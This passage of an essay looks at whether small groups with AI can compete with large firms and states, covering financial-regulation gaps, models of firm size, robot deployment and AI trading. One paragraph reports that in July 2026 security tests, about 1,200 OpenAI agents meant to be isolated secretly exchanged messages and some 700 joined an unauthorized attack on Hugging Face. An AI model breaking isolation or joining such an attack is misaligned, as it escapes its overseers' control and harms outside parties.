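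Bearer shares were easier to deal with, since a government can abolish them without checking anyone's identity. Britain did so in 2015, a 2021 law banned companies in the United States from issuing them, and in 2022 FATF told all countries to prohibit new ones. Owners can still hide behind a nominee, who lends their name for a fee, or behind a chain of companies in several countries. Britain's earlier rules missed much of this. In one sample of British homes held through offshore companies, UK residents were the real owners of at least 15%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain announced that foreign companies would have to name the owners behind their property, and Alstadsæter and colleagues report that purchases from tax havens fell. The United States has since dropped a similar requirement for its own companies.

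### Private digital money

Banks check who their customers are, so people who wanted to avoid those checks looked for another way to send money. An early one was e-gold, co-founded in 1996 by the American oncologist Douglas Jackson. Customers could open an account without proving who they were, buy claims on stored gold and send them to each other online. By the mid-2000s its users included fraudsters and sellers of stolen card details. In 2007 federal prosecutors charged the company and its owners with money laundering and transmitting money without a licence, and the defendants pleaded guilty the next year.

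Arthur Budovsky ran a business exchanging e-gold in New York, then moved to Costa Rica and built a successor called Liberty Reserve. According to the American indictment of 2013, it had more than a million users and had laundered about $6 billion. An undercover agent opened an account as Joe Bogus, of "Completely Made Up City". Moving abroad did not protect Budovsky. Spanish police arrested him, Costa Rica helped with the investigation, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The prosecutions ended both businesses, but their effect on crime is much harder to measure, since users could move to other services and eventually to Bitcoin, which has no company behind it to prosecute.

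Governments therefore turned to the exchanges where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. In 2019 FATF extended its "travel rule" to them. The rule, which banks already followed, requires information about the sender and recipient to accompany a payment. By June 2025 FATF counted 99 jurisdictions that had passed the necessary laws or were passing them. The rule covers only transfers that pass through a business. When two people send cryptocurrency directly between wallets they control, no business is involved that could collect their names.

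Tornado Cash was a harder problem. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger on which anyone can trace payments between accounts. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 10 units of Ethereum's currency, into a common pool and keep a secret code. Later they withdraw the same amount to a fresh account by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. An observer can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot match them. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main programs, so nobody could alter them or switch them off.

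The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But $7 billion was close to the total amount that had passed through the service. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that about $1.5 billion of it was the proceeds of crime.

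The programs kept running, but the website went offline, the software platform GitHub took down the code, and Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze funds at the listed addresses. Chainalysis, another tracing company, found that inflows fell by 68% over the next 30 days. But in March 2024 Elliptic reported that the North Korean hackers had returned. It suggested that they had few large alternatives left because police had shut down similar services that did have operators.

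Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with them. The Treasury had relied on a law that lets it block the property of foreign persons. The judges held that programs no one can own, control or withhold from others are not property under that law. They added that updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against the people who wrote the software. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 an American jury found Roman Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges. These cases cannot stop the existing programs, but they may well discourage developers from writing new ones.

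### What the successful closures had in common

Each time a state closed a gap, it had an intermediary it could identify and punish. FATCA works through banks, the travel rule through exchanges, and the ban on bearer shares through the companies that issue them. At least one state was also large enough to punish refusal. Havens had turned down rich countries' requests since the late 1990s, then gave in within five days when the G20 threatened them. The experiment with shell companies also suggests that penalties matter, since a rule without a credible penalty did little.

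Governments also needed a reason to act when they did, such as the need for tax revenue after the financial crisis or the invasion of Ukraine. A small lender that cheats its customers may cause a scandal, but one that quietly serves people whom banks reject may give officials no reason to spend time on it. Incumbents might still complain, but it is hard to tell from these histories whether that would be enough to make governments act, because the banks and service providers in them mostly profited from the gap and had to be forced to close it.

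Gaps can stay open when large incumbents benefit from them, as corporate tax shows. According to Alstadsæter and colleagues, multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion in profits to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of what they earned outside their home countries. Seven years of international effort to curb the practice had made no clear difference. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15%, but exemptions have since cut the expected revenue roughly in half. Meanwhile, governments had reduced evasion by wealthy individuals by about two-thirds. The contrast fits the forecast rather well, since a small group will often use a gap that incumbents do not need.

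### The gaps that stayed open

These histories are a biased sample. Governments publicize their victories, courts leave records, and researchers can measure the change when a new rule takes effect. Gaps that officials never noticed, or noticed and decided to tolerate, leave much less evidence. The three cases therefore show that states can close gaps under certain conditions, but not how often they do.

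Encryption is a well-documented case in which a state failed to close a gap. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid these restrictions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, and by then large companies needed the gap to stay open too.

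The software was also easy to copy, much like Tornado Cash and open-weight AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which states can control by restricting enriched uranium. AI has no physical equivalent, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A state that relies on a single point of control could lose that control if one advance made models cheaper to train.

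Software without an operator is therefore an exception to the pattern, but mainly for what the software can do by itself. No regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, just as the Treasury could not switch off Tornado Cash. But because each clinic has a street address, a state health department could still close a clinic chain that used such a model to plan its business.

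## What happens when large organizations use the same AI

A clinic chain with a licence and a clean record can still fail because a larger chain nearby uses the same AI. The third forecast is that small groups will be able to do much more than before but will gain no ground on their rivals, and may even lose some. AI and rented services let Medvi's two brothers do far more than they could have before, yet Hims & Hers still made more profit.

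This forecast requires only that a small group's rivals buy AI too. It could come true even if no regulator objected to the group and AI became as capable as Altman expects.

### Shares and thresholds

Economists often describe a contest with a formula in which each side's share of the prize is its strength divided by the total strength. Gordon Tullock used a version of it in 1980 to study how much people spend on seeking favours from the state. If a small group has a strength of 1 and a large firm has 100, the group's share is 1/101, or about 1%. Under this formula, AI changes that share only if it multiplies one side's strength by more than the other's.

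| What AI does | Group's strength | Firm's strength | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Multiplies both by 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Adds 50 to both | 51 | 150 | 25.4% |
| Multiplies the group by 10 and the firm by 2 | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Multiplies the group by 10 and the firm by 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

AI multiplies an organization's existing strength when it makes each dollar or employee more productive. If AI doubles the number of customers each advertisement brings in, a company with 100 times the budget still wins 100 times as many customers. Similarly, a trader with more capital earns more from the same forecast, at least until the trades are large enough to move the price.

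When AI supplies a skill that only one side had, it offers both sides about the same help, but the side that lacked the skill gains more. A dozen founders negotiating a lease without a lawyer gain a lot from competent legal advice, while a landlord who already employs lawyers gains little. The founders' share then rises sharply, though the landlord can win some of it back by paying for better AI.

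In some contests, the stronger side wins more than its share of the total strength. If the prize is divided in proportion to the square of each side's strength, adding 50 to both gives the group about 10% instead of 25%. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give algorithmic trading as an example, because a slightly faster trader can take a profit before anyone else does. They also expect small differences between AI models to matter in court cases and in competition for audiences.

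A task with a fixed threshold is different, because a rival's strength doesn't affect the result. If a licence application needs a strength of 10, a group that AI lifts from 1 to 10 gets it, even though the group would still win only 1% of a contest. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about performance ceilings. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leading developer gains almost nothing from doing it better, and others can catch up.

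Small groups should therefore do best at work that just has to meet a set standard. But meeting the standard often only allows a group to compete. A licensed clinic chain still has to compete for doctors and patients. A regulator that receives thousands of adequate applications may also limit the number of licences, making applicants compete for them.

### Who gets new capabilities first

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on compute. Efficiency rises as chips deliver more computing power per dollar and as better algorithms need fewer operations. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

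Greater efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy better performance (the performance effect). The leaders benefit from the same advance, so small developers can gain new abilities without getting any closer to them.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with a certain "Capability X". After one improvement in efficiency the large investor can, after another the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor and the company have far better models than the individual does.

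The curves in this example are conceptual, so they can't show how large the gap will be or how long it will last. The example also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that everyone uses only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers have raised their budgets faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

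A dozen people who want to run clinics don't need to train a model. They can rent one of the best or download an open-weight model, which may be some months behind. The price and terms of access therefore matter more to them than the cost of training.

Those terms can favour large organizations, as they did when selected companies and agencies regained access to Claude Mythos 5 before the export controls ended. There can be good reasons to restrict a model. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most expensive models, and they want governments to be ready to slow the spread of the worst of these capabilities. But even a justified restriction gives the chosen organizations a head start, which some may use to win customers who later find it hard to switch.

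Even if everyone could use the same models, some could afford to use them more. If everyone had a loyal AI representative to bargain and argue for them, companies would have representatives too, and could pay for stronger models or let them work longer on each problem. Today one person can outwit a large company partly because the company also relies on human brains and may negotiate no better than its best employee. The person loses that protection if the company can buy better thinking. A company's agents can also share information and follow one plan, while the agents of its customers or small rivals each serve a different client.

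Some experimental evidence supports the worry about unequal representatives. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which some AI agents got much better deals than others. Having a weaker representative should matter less where more thinking soon stops helping. In a dispute over an unpaid invoice, for example, a competent representative may do as well as a brilliant one.

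### Why firms might shrink and then grow

Large organizations also have to get thousands of people to work together, a problem that small groups mostly avoid. If AI solved that problem, it might help large organizations more than small ones. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the limits on a firm's size come largely from human traits. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather work less, whereas AI agents might share information almost instantly and not shirk.

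Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. They distinguish competence, which is how well a person or AI agent does tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

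Here L is the firm's competence, φ is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work, and y* is the workers' average ability to coordinate. As the firm grows, the gains from dividing up the work rise quickly and then level off. If y* is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because workers spend more time in meetings and lose details when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest where one more worker would add as much friction as benefit, which happens at the size

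m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

If φ is 7/4 and y* is 3/4, the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6 coders. Six coders produce 29.8 units together and 21.8 if each works alone. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve.

More competent workers make a firm more productive but don't change its best size, because competence doesn't appear in the formula for that size. Better coordination raises the best size, from 6 when y* is 0.75 to 16.5 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. If y* is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

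In this model, firms may shrink at first, because a manager can do more with competent AI agents even though the agents don't yet work well together. People with complementary skills also do well at this stage, which would suit a dozen well-chosen founders. A balanced team of coders and writers produces 13.8 units per worker, compared with 5.0 for a team of only coders, and can outperform an AI that is better than the average person at everything.

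Once the AI's own y* passes 1, one giant AI firm takes over nearly all production in a large enough market. Human and mixed firms can still survive in niche markets too small for the giant's scale to matter. If coordination keeps improving, the giant eventually needs fewer agents, because it can already make as much as its customers want.

Imas and colleagues emphasize that these outcomes follow from their assumptions and aren't forecasts. They call the formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'". They also think regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking over in practice.

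A giant AI firm could also have few human employees. The model counts copies of an AI as workers, so a dozen people could own a firm with a million of them. In the model, anyone can rent any number of copies at the same price. Real founders would have to pay for the computing before the sales came in, while an incumbent could pay for it out of existing revenue. Whether AI that coordinates well helps small groups or large ones may therefore depend on who can raise the money to run it.

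### How well AI agents work together

AI agents still seem far from the point where a larger team is always better. Imas and colleagues cite tests by Cemri and colleagues (2025) in which systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information or didn't check the work properly. In tests by Kim and colleagues (2025), adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. These 2025 tests may understate what the latest models can do.

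More recently, Toby Ord (2026) estimated that the exponent relating the number of agents to their output is between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents would raise output by about 40% to 60%. The estimate leaves out the time saved by using many agents, which is a large benefit. In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said agents that train together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the work. He attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

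Agents can also work together toward the wrong goal. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of organization, because the agents acted on shared false beliefs about how the tests would be scored. But the incident also suggests that large numbers of agents can already coordinate to some extent without being asked.

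Poor coordination among AI agents holds back both a large company that wants to replace whole departments with them and a small group that hopes to use them to do a department's work. The company can at least keep its human managers while the technology improves.

### Head office or independent seller

A large firm also has to get knowledge from the people who have it to the people who make decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather everything that people know about their own time and place. The manager of a chain café, for example, knows what people in the neighbourhood like. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case for local control because it can turn the manager's knowledge into data that head office can copy, and because it lets head office process far more data at once.

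Their model compares a chain that owns its cafés with one whose managers own them. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to put effort into them, because they keep something valuable if they fall out with head office. But head office can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all. With two cafés, central ownership is always more efficient if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office runs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value the manager could get without head office.

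When a chain has many cafés, the result also depends on how many of them head office can keep track of. In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 before central ownership is certain to win if head office can process information from only 20 cafés. If AI lets it process information from all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.2.

Retail shows how this can happen. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would sell. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. However, most of this happened before today's AI existed, and better information was only one of large chains' advantages.

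The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from head office to franchisees. Head office often knows more than a franchisee about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local manager's job is already in the franchise manual. If AI supplied head office's expertise, the franchisee might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but think large gains from coordination would still favour central control.

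Goldfarb also points to the millions of independent sellers who use Amazon and Shopify for payments, logistics and data analysis. These platforms let small firms benefit from coordination while making their own business decisions. But the sellers still depend on a large company that also gains from AI. His other evidence includes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. AI clearly helped these individuals in absolute terms, but a large company's teams will have AI too.

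Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include Altman's one-person, billion-dollar company among the ways AI might increase concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign that individuals can compete with corporations. A dozen people could even become the head office in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model and run forty clinics from one room. But the group would have to acquire the clinics and years of patient data that an existing chain would already have. Goldfarb himself says decentralization depends on widespread access to AI.

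### How quickly large firms reorganize

Small groups could still gain on large firms for a while if those firms are slow to change. A new company can build its work around AI from the beginning, but an old one has to persuade managers to give up staff and sometimes their own jobs. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a 2002 study by Bresnahan and colleagues, which found that spending on information technology was associated with larger productivity gains when firms also reorganized. A large firm that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else may get much less from AI than a start-up does.

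Recent data on companies partly fit this picture. Imas and colleagues report that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, and have proportionally fewer managers and entry-level workers. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine jobs without reducing total employment. But Ewens and Giroud (2025), whom Farach cites, found in a sample of more than 3,100 American public companies that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI.

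These studies look at how companies organize themselves, so they can't show whether small firms are catching up in sales or profits. Wide use of AI by individuals doesn't show this either. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, but many of them work for large companies. Large firms can also adopt a new technology quickly when it suits them. By 2000, more than 90% of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services.

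Farach suggests a limit on large firms that could last longer. He assumes that AI can take over a manager's routine coordination but that some important decisions will still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If those decisions take 5% of a manager's time for each person supervised, the manager can supervise at most 20 people, however good the AI becomes. Farach assumes, but has not measured, that these decisions will always take some minimum amount of time, and without that minimum the limit disappears.

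A limit of this kind might not help small groups, though. Farach says a separate test would be needed to show whether it applies to people who supervise AI agents. If it does, twelve founders could together oversee at most 240 agents, while a firm with 1,000 managers could oversee up to 20,000. The large firm could also hire more managers more easily.

A large firm that cannot reorganize quickly can also buy a small one that does not need to. A sale like Base44's to Wix can make a founder rich, but the large firm then owns the product.

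## Whether robots will replace the people a physical project needs

Even with better software, a clinic still needs people to fit it out and draw patients' blood, whether it belongs to a large chain or to a dozen founders. On the durability test, this is a transitional bottleneck, and the first forecast relies on robots to end it. The robots would have to be general-purpose, meaning they could do a new task in a new place without engineers rebuilding the site or reprogramming them.

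Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on robots in car plants, explains that conventional industrial robots work best when the manufacturer builds the whole line around them, and that refitting an older plant often costs more than the robot. Carmakers are interested in humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, because they could work in halls designed for people. Clinics, shops and offices are also designed for people.

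### How robots learn, and how they fail

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "open the fridge door" into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained one. The company started with a model that could already interpret pictures and text, then trained it on recordings of robots at work to predict which movements come next. The model predicts about a second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out at most half of it before the model predicts again from new images. The company included recordings of failures, and it labelled recordings for quality and mistakes so that it could later ask the model for top quality and no mistakes.

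π0.7 followed instructions much better than the company's earlier models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't trained on, with a person coaching it through each step. But training data for robots is scarce. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger, points out that chatbots could learn from huge collections of text, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists, and the leading makers keep their own recordings private.

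Small changes can make a trained robot fail. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot that had learned to put a shuttlecock on a plate failed all ten times when the objects were in unfamiliar positions, then succeeded seven times out of ten after further practice. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, the best model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from its training. Robots can handle changes better if they have practised the exact task. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a robot trained on six real tasks achieved 81.9% success on them despite changes in lighting, background and the position of objects.

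A robot is more likely to fail at a job with more steps. If it completes each step 80% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 51% for three steps and 11% for ten. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses this calculation as a reference for its tests in simulated kitchens. Of the 53 failures it examined, 47 happened while the robot was handling objects and one came from planning the task. Access to cheap AI would have prevented few of these failures unless the AI also improved the robot's control of its hands.

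### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot models on 42 simulated two-armed tasks. The best model succeeded 8.8% of the time. Experts who steered the simulated arms through virtual-reality controls succeeded 76% of the time, so the arms could do most of the work if they were controlled well enough. One group of tasks had no demonstrations for the models to learn from, which makes it the closest to a test of general-purpose ability. The best model succeeded less than 2% of the time on these tasks, and the experts about 80%. With real robots, the best of ten models succeeded in 12.8% of 180 trials.

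Those results are from July 2026, and a model not designed specifically for robots has since done far better in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), published in October, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. The researchers first gave it demonstrations, and they allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled its success. Astra also spent an average of 55 minutes computing on tasks that normally allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement. The delay didn't hurt its results because the simulator paused while the model computed.

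The researchers then had Astra control eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. It was given no demonstrations and usually had an hour for each attempt. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, and one arm folded cloth in 2 of 4. A wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 trials that involved finding its way around and searching for things. Across three set-ups, Astra failed all 11 times it tried to insert a plug.

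More time didn't help as much as it had in simulation. Bad contacts triggered safety stops, and one robot hand reached 62°C after repeated grasps. The humanoid needed more than an hour for a single handling task because Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating. In a simulated flat where time kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. A clinic might accept such delays from a robot that restocks shelves overnight, but not from one that handles patients.

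A robot may also do well in one building and badly in the next. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma model on household tasks in one simulated house and then in ten others. Gemma's success rate on the same tasks fell from 60.3% to 42.0%. Researchers ran one cooking task in eight of the new homes, and in seven of them Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it. Forty clinics would all have different layouts, so a good trial in the first would not show that the robot was ready for the rest.

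### Robots in factories

Agility Robotics, an American company, supplies its humanoid robot Digit to a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. The trip takes about a minute, and the robot works two four-hour shifts. It can't detect people nearby, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier. Agility's engineers map the site in advance and configure each task.

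A robot from another American company, Figure, spent 11 months at a BMW plant in the same state. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) gives Figure's own numbers, which BMW has not disputed. The robot worked for more than 1,250 hours and moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour. These numbers show that it could keep working, but not whether it could match a person, because carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons of speed, according to Centrum.cz. The robot did the same operation throughout, in a space prepared for it.

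The Chinese company UBTech has been more open about speed. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said its Walker S2 robots reach 30% to 50% of human productivity, and only in some tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTech wants to raise this to 80% by 2027. People still have to change the robot's hands between tasks. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, takes the 30% to 50% figure as a sign that humanoids are still early prototypes (*UBTech*).

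A year-long deployment at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings suggests a similar pace. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, robots from the company Leju take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but they work at about 40% of the worker's speed. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

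Setting up the first robot can take much longer than adding more. Agibot, one of the largest makers of humanoids, says its first factory workstation took about four months to get running and later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. A group with one workshop would have to wait the full four months and would have no later copies to spread the setup cost over.

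Buyers still have little evidence of what they get for their money. On 29 October 2026 Agibot proposed a new measure of useful robot work, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark. It would make fleets easier to compare but wouldn't show whether they pay for themselves, a gap noted in the headline of PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. One maker, Aitu, whose robots separate and position fabric in Chinese garment factories, does expect a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids "are still at the learning stage" and can't run a whole production flow without people.

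### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility says each Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20. To compare them fairly, we have to divide the robot's price by its output relative to a person's:

cost of one human-equivalent hour = price of a robot hour ÷ share of a person's output

If a robot does half as much work as a person, it would cost $20 to $50 to do what a person does in an hour. The cost would be $33 to $83 at 30% of a person's output, and $12.50 to $31.25 at UBTech's 80% target. These figures are only illustrations, because they combine Digit's price with the Walker S2's productivity, and Digit may be faster or slower. An employer also pays more than the $20 wage once taxes and insurance are included.

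Idle time could also be a particular problem for small groups. If a clinic has to rent a robot for an eight-hour shift but has only two hours of work for it, each useful hour costs $40 to $100, before adjusting for the robot's speed. A factory that runs day and night can spread the cost over many more hours. Roland Berger says advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use, so an owner has to keep replacing them.

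### Fast and slow forecasts

| What is forecast | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | UBTech's target in Ngo: 80% of human productivity by 2027 | City News Service: no welding, painting or wiring in car production for at least eight years |
| Work in open-ended settings | Roland Berger: five years away | Roland Berger: ten years away |
| Price of an advanced humanoid | Roland Berger: $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 | Morgan Stanley, cited by Interesting Engineering: $50,000 by 2050 |
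| Humanoids shipped a year by 2035 | Omdia, cited by Ngo: 2.6 million | Goldman Sachs, cited by Interesting Engineering: 1.4 million |

Roland Berger also projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour, far below what Schaeffler pays today. But companies in this industry have missed their targets before. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in its factories by the end of 2025. By July 2026, Tesla had not reported any robots from its new production line.

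Sales forecasts are also a poor guide to what robots will be able to do. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but Interesting Engineering reports that 70% to 74% went to universities and research institutions and only about 9% to industry. Even if companies sell a million robots, each one could be repeating a single task.

Astra's results are a reason to take the faster forecasts seriously when they concern planning or handling simple objects. They give much less support to forecasts that robots will soon plug in equipment or draw blood, which require precise contact. The first useful robots for a small clinic chain will probably move supplies, and the founders will need nurses for much longer than they need people to move supplies.

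### If robots became good and cheap

A dozen founders can already hire builders, cleaners and drivers, much as Medvi paid outside doctors and pharmacies. Cheap robots would lower their costs without giving them a wholly new ability. Suppose fitting out a clinic costs $400,000, half of it for labour. With free labour, fitting out forty clinics would cost $8 million instead of $16 million. The founders would still have to raise the $8 million, find forty sites, buy materials and pass inspections. A rival with more robots would save money too.

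Robots could even increase the money a group needs at the start, because it can pay contractors as the work proceeds but has to buy a robot before using it. The trade publication IIoT World cites an average price of about $114,700 in 2024. At that price, 100 robots would cost nearly $11.5 million. At Roland Berger's price for 2035, they would cost $2 million to $3 million. Robots would help most where workers are scarce, such as in a remote town where a clinic can't find a nurse at any wage it can afford.

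### Who can stop a robot

Leasing avoids the purchase price, and IIoT World describes it as the main commercial model in Western countries. But the lessor can end the contract or refuse repairs. If the robot needs software on the maker's servers, the maker could also stop it remotely, as Anthropic cut off all Claude Fable 5 users at once when it suspended the model. A group whose robots ran on Astra would depend on OpenAI, as Cursor did.

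A group would have more independence if it owned its robots and ran them on open-weight models. Some of these models can be downloaded, because RoboDojo lists a result as verified only if the developer releases the trained model, but even the best in July failed at most tasks. The group would still need spare parts, and governments can restrict which robots it may buy. According to IIoT World, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on 29 July 2026 but exempted robot models already registered for sale. Chinese buyers and makers dominate the market, and more than 80% of the humanoids installed in 2025 were in China.

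Safety rules also limit where robots can work. Roland Berger explains that existing standards cover machines in fixed, enclosed zones and collaborative robots that operate within defined limits. Humanoids move around, change tools and handle many different objects, so these standards don't fit them. The firm expects new international standards to take at least two to three years, and says it is unclear who is responsible when an AI-driven robot makes a physical error.

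A factory can work around this problem with a barrier, but a clinic can't put one between a robot and the patient whose blood it is drawing. IIoT World reports that Schaeffler expects a version of Digit to be able to work without a barrier by the end of 2026. Besides the regulator's permission, the founders would need an insurer willing to cover the robot.

### Workers who can refuse or talk

Someone who holds the first forecast could reply that robots do more than save wages, because hired people can refuse to work. Builders can walk off a site, a nurse can report unsafe care, and any of them can tell a journalist or a court what they saw. If 500 robots did the work instead, only the dozen founders would have to agree to it and keep quiet.

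This would matter little to a lawful clinic chain, which needs the trust of patients and officials anyway, but much more to a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Most contractors would refuse to help such a group if they understood its plans, so hiring them is a poor substitute for using robots. The fact that labour is already for sale therefore doesn't rebut the argument.

But robots may offer less secrecy than this suggests. They carry cameras, and Tam says future Walkers will benefit from data collected in factories where the current ones work. A maker with access to such recordings could learn more about a project than any single employee. To keep its work secret, the group would need robots that send no data back to their maker, and it would have to replace the robots' hands about once a year without telling the maker what wore them out.

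## Whether AI-run trading can supply a small group's capital

Even if robots fitted out forty clinics for free, the founders would still need $8 million for everything else. They could ask investors, who would want to see a track record, or try to make the money by trading. Trading needs few people and very little trust. Most buyers and sellers on an exchange never learn who is on the other side, so a good trade makes money for twelve unknown people just as it does for a bank.

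Dario Amodei has reportedly named trading as an early opportunity for this reason. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, asked him whether one person could build a billion-dollar business with AI. According to Glasp's *The Three-Person Unicorn*, Amodei said it could happen as soon as the next year, and later told reporters that the odds were 70 to 80%. He expected it first in fields "where you don't need a lot of human-institution-centric stuff to make money", such as developer tools and proprietary trading, in which a firm trades with its own money. Glasp cites no recording or transcript for that phrase, so the wording is less certain than the forecast. Eastern Eye reports that he said a year later that the forecast was on track.

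### Why profits shrink

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that market prices can never reflect all available information, because if they did, nobody would pay to gather it. Prices must leave informed traders enough profit to cover what they spend on information. A group that gets cheap AI analysis before its rivals could earn more than it spends on that analysis for a while. Once its rivals have the same analysis, their trades move prices and the extra profit disappears.

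David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) measured this effect for 97 patterns that academic studies had found in stock returns. The profits from trading on a pattern were 26% lower after the period the original study covered, and 58% lower after publication. Statistical flukes in the original results account for at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the studies. A pattern that once earned 10% a year would earn about 4.2% after publication.

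Success can also reduce a fund's returns. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green (2004) modelled investors who move their money to whichever manager has done best. A skilled manager has a limited supply of good trades, so each extra dollar earns less. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more than an index fund would return, and the manager keeps the gains as fees. A group that invests only its own winnings doesn't take in outside money, but it still has a larger sum to invest each year.

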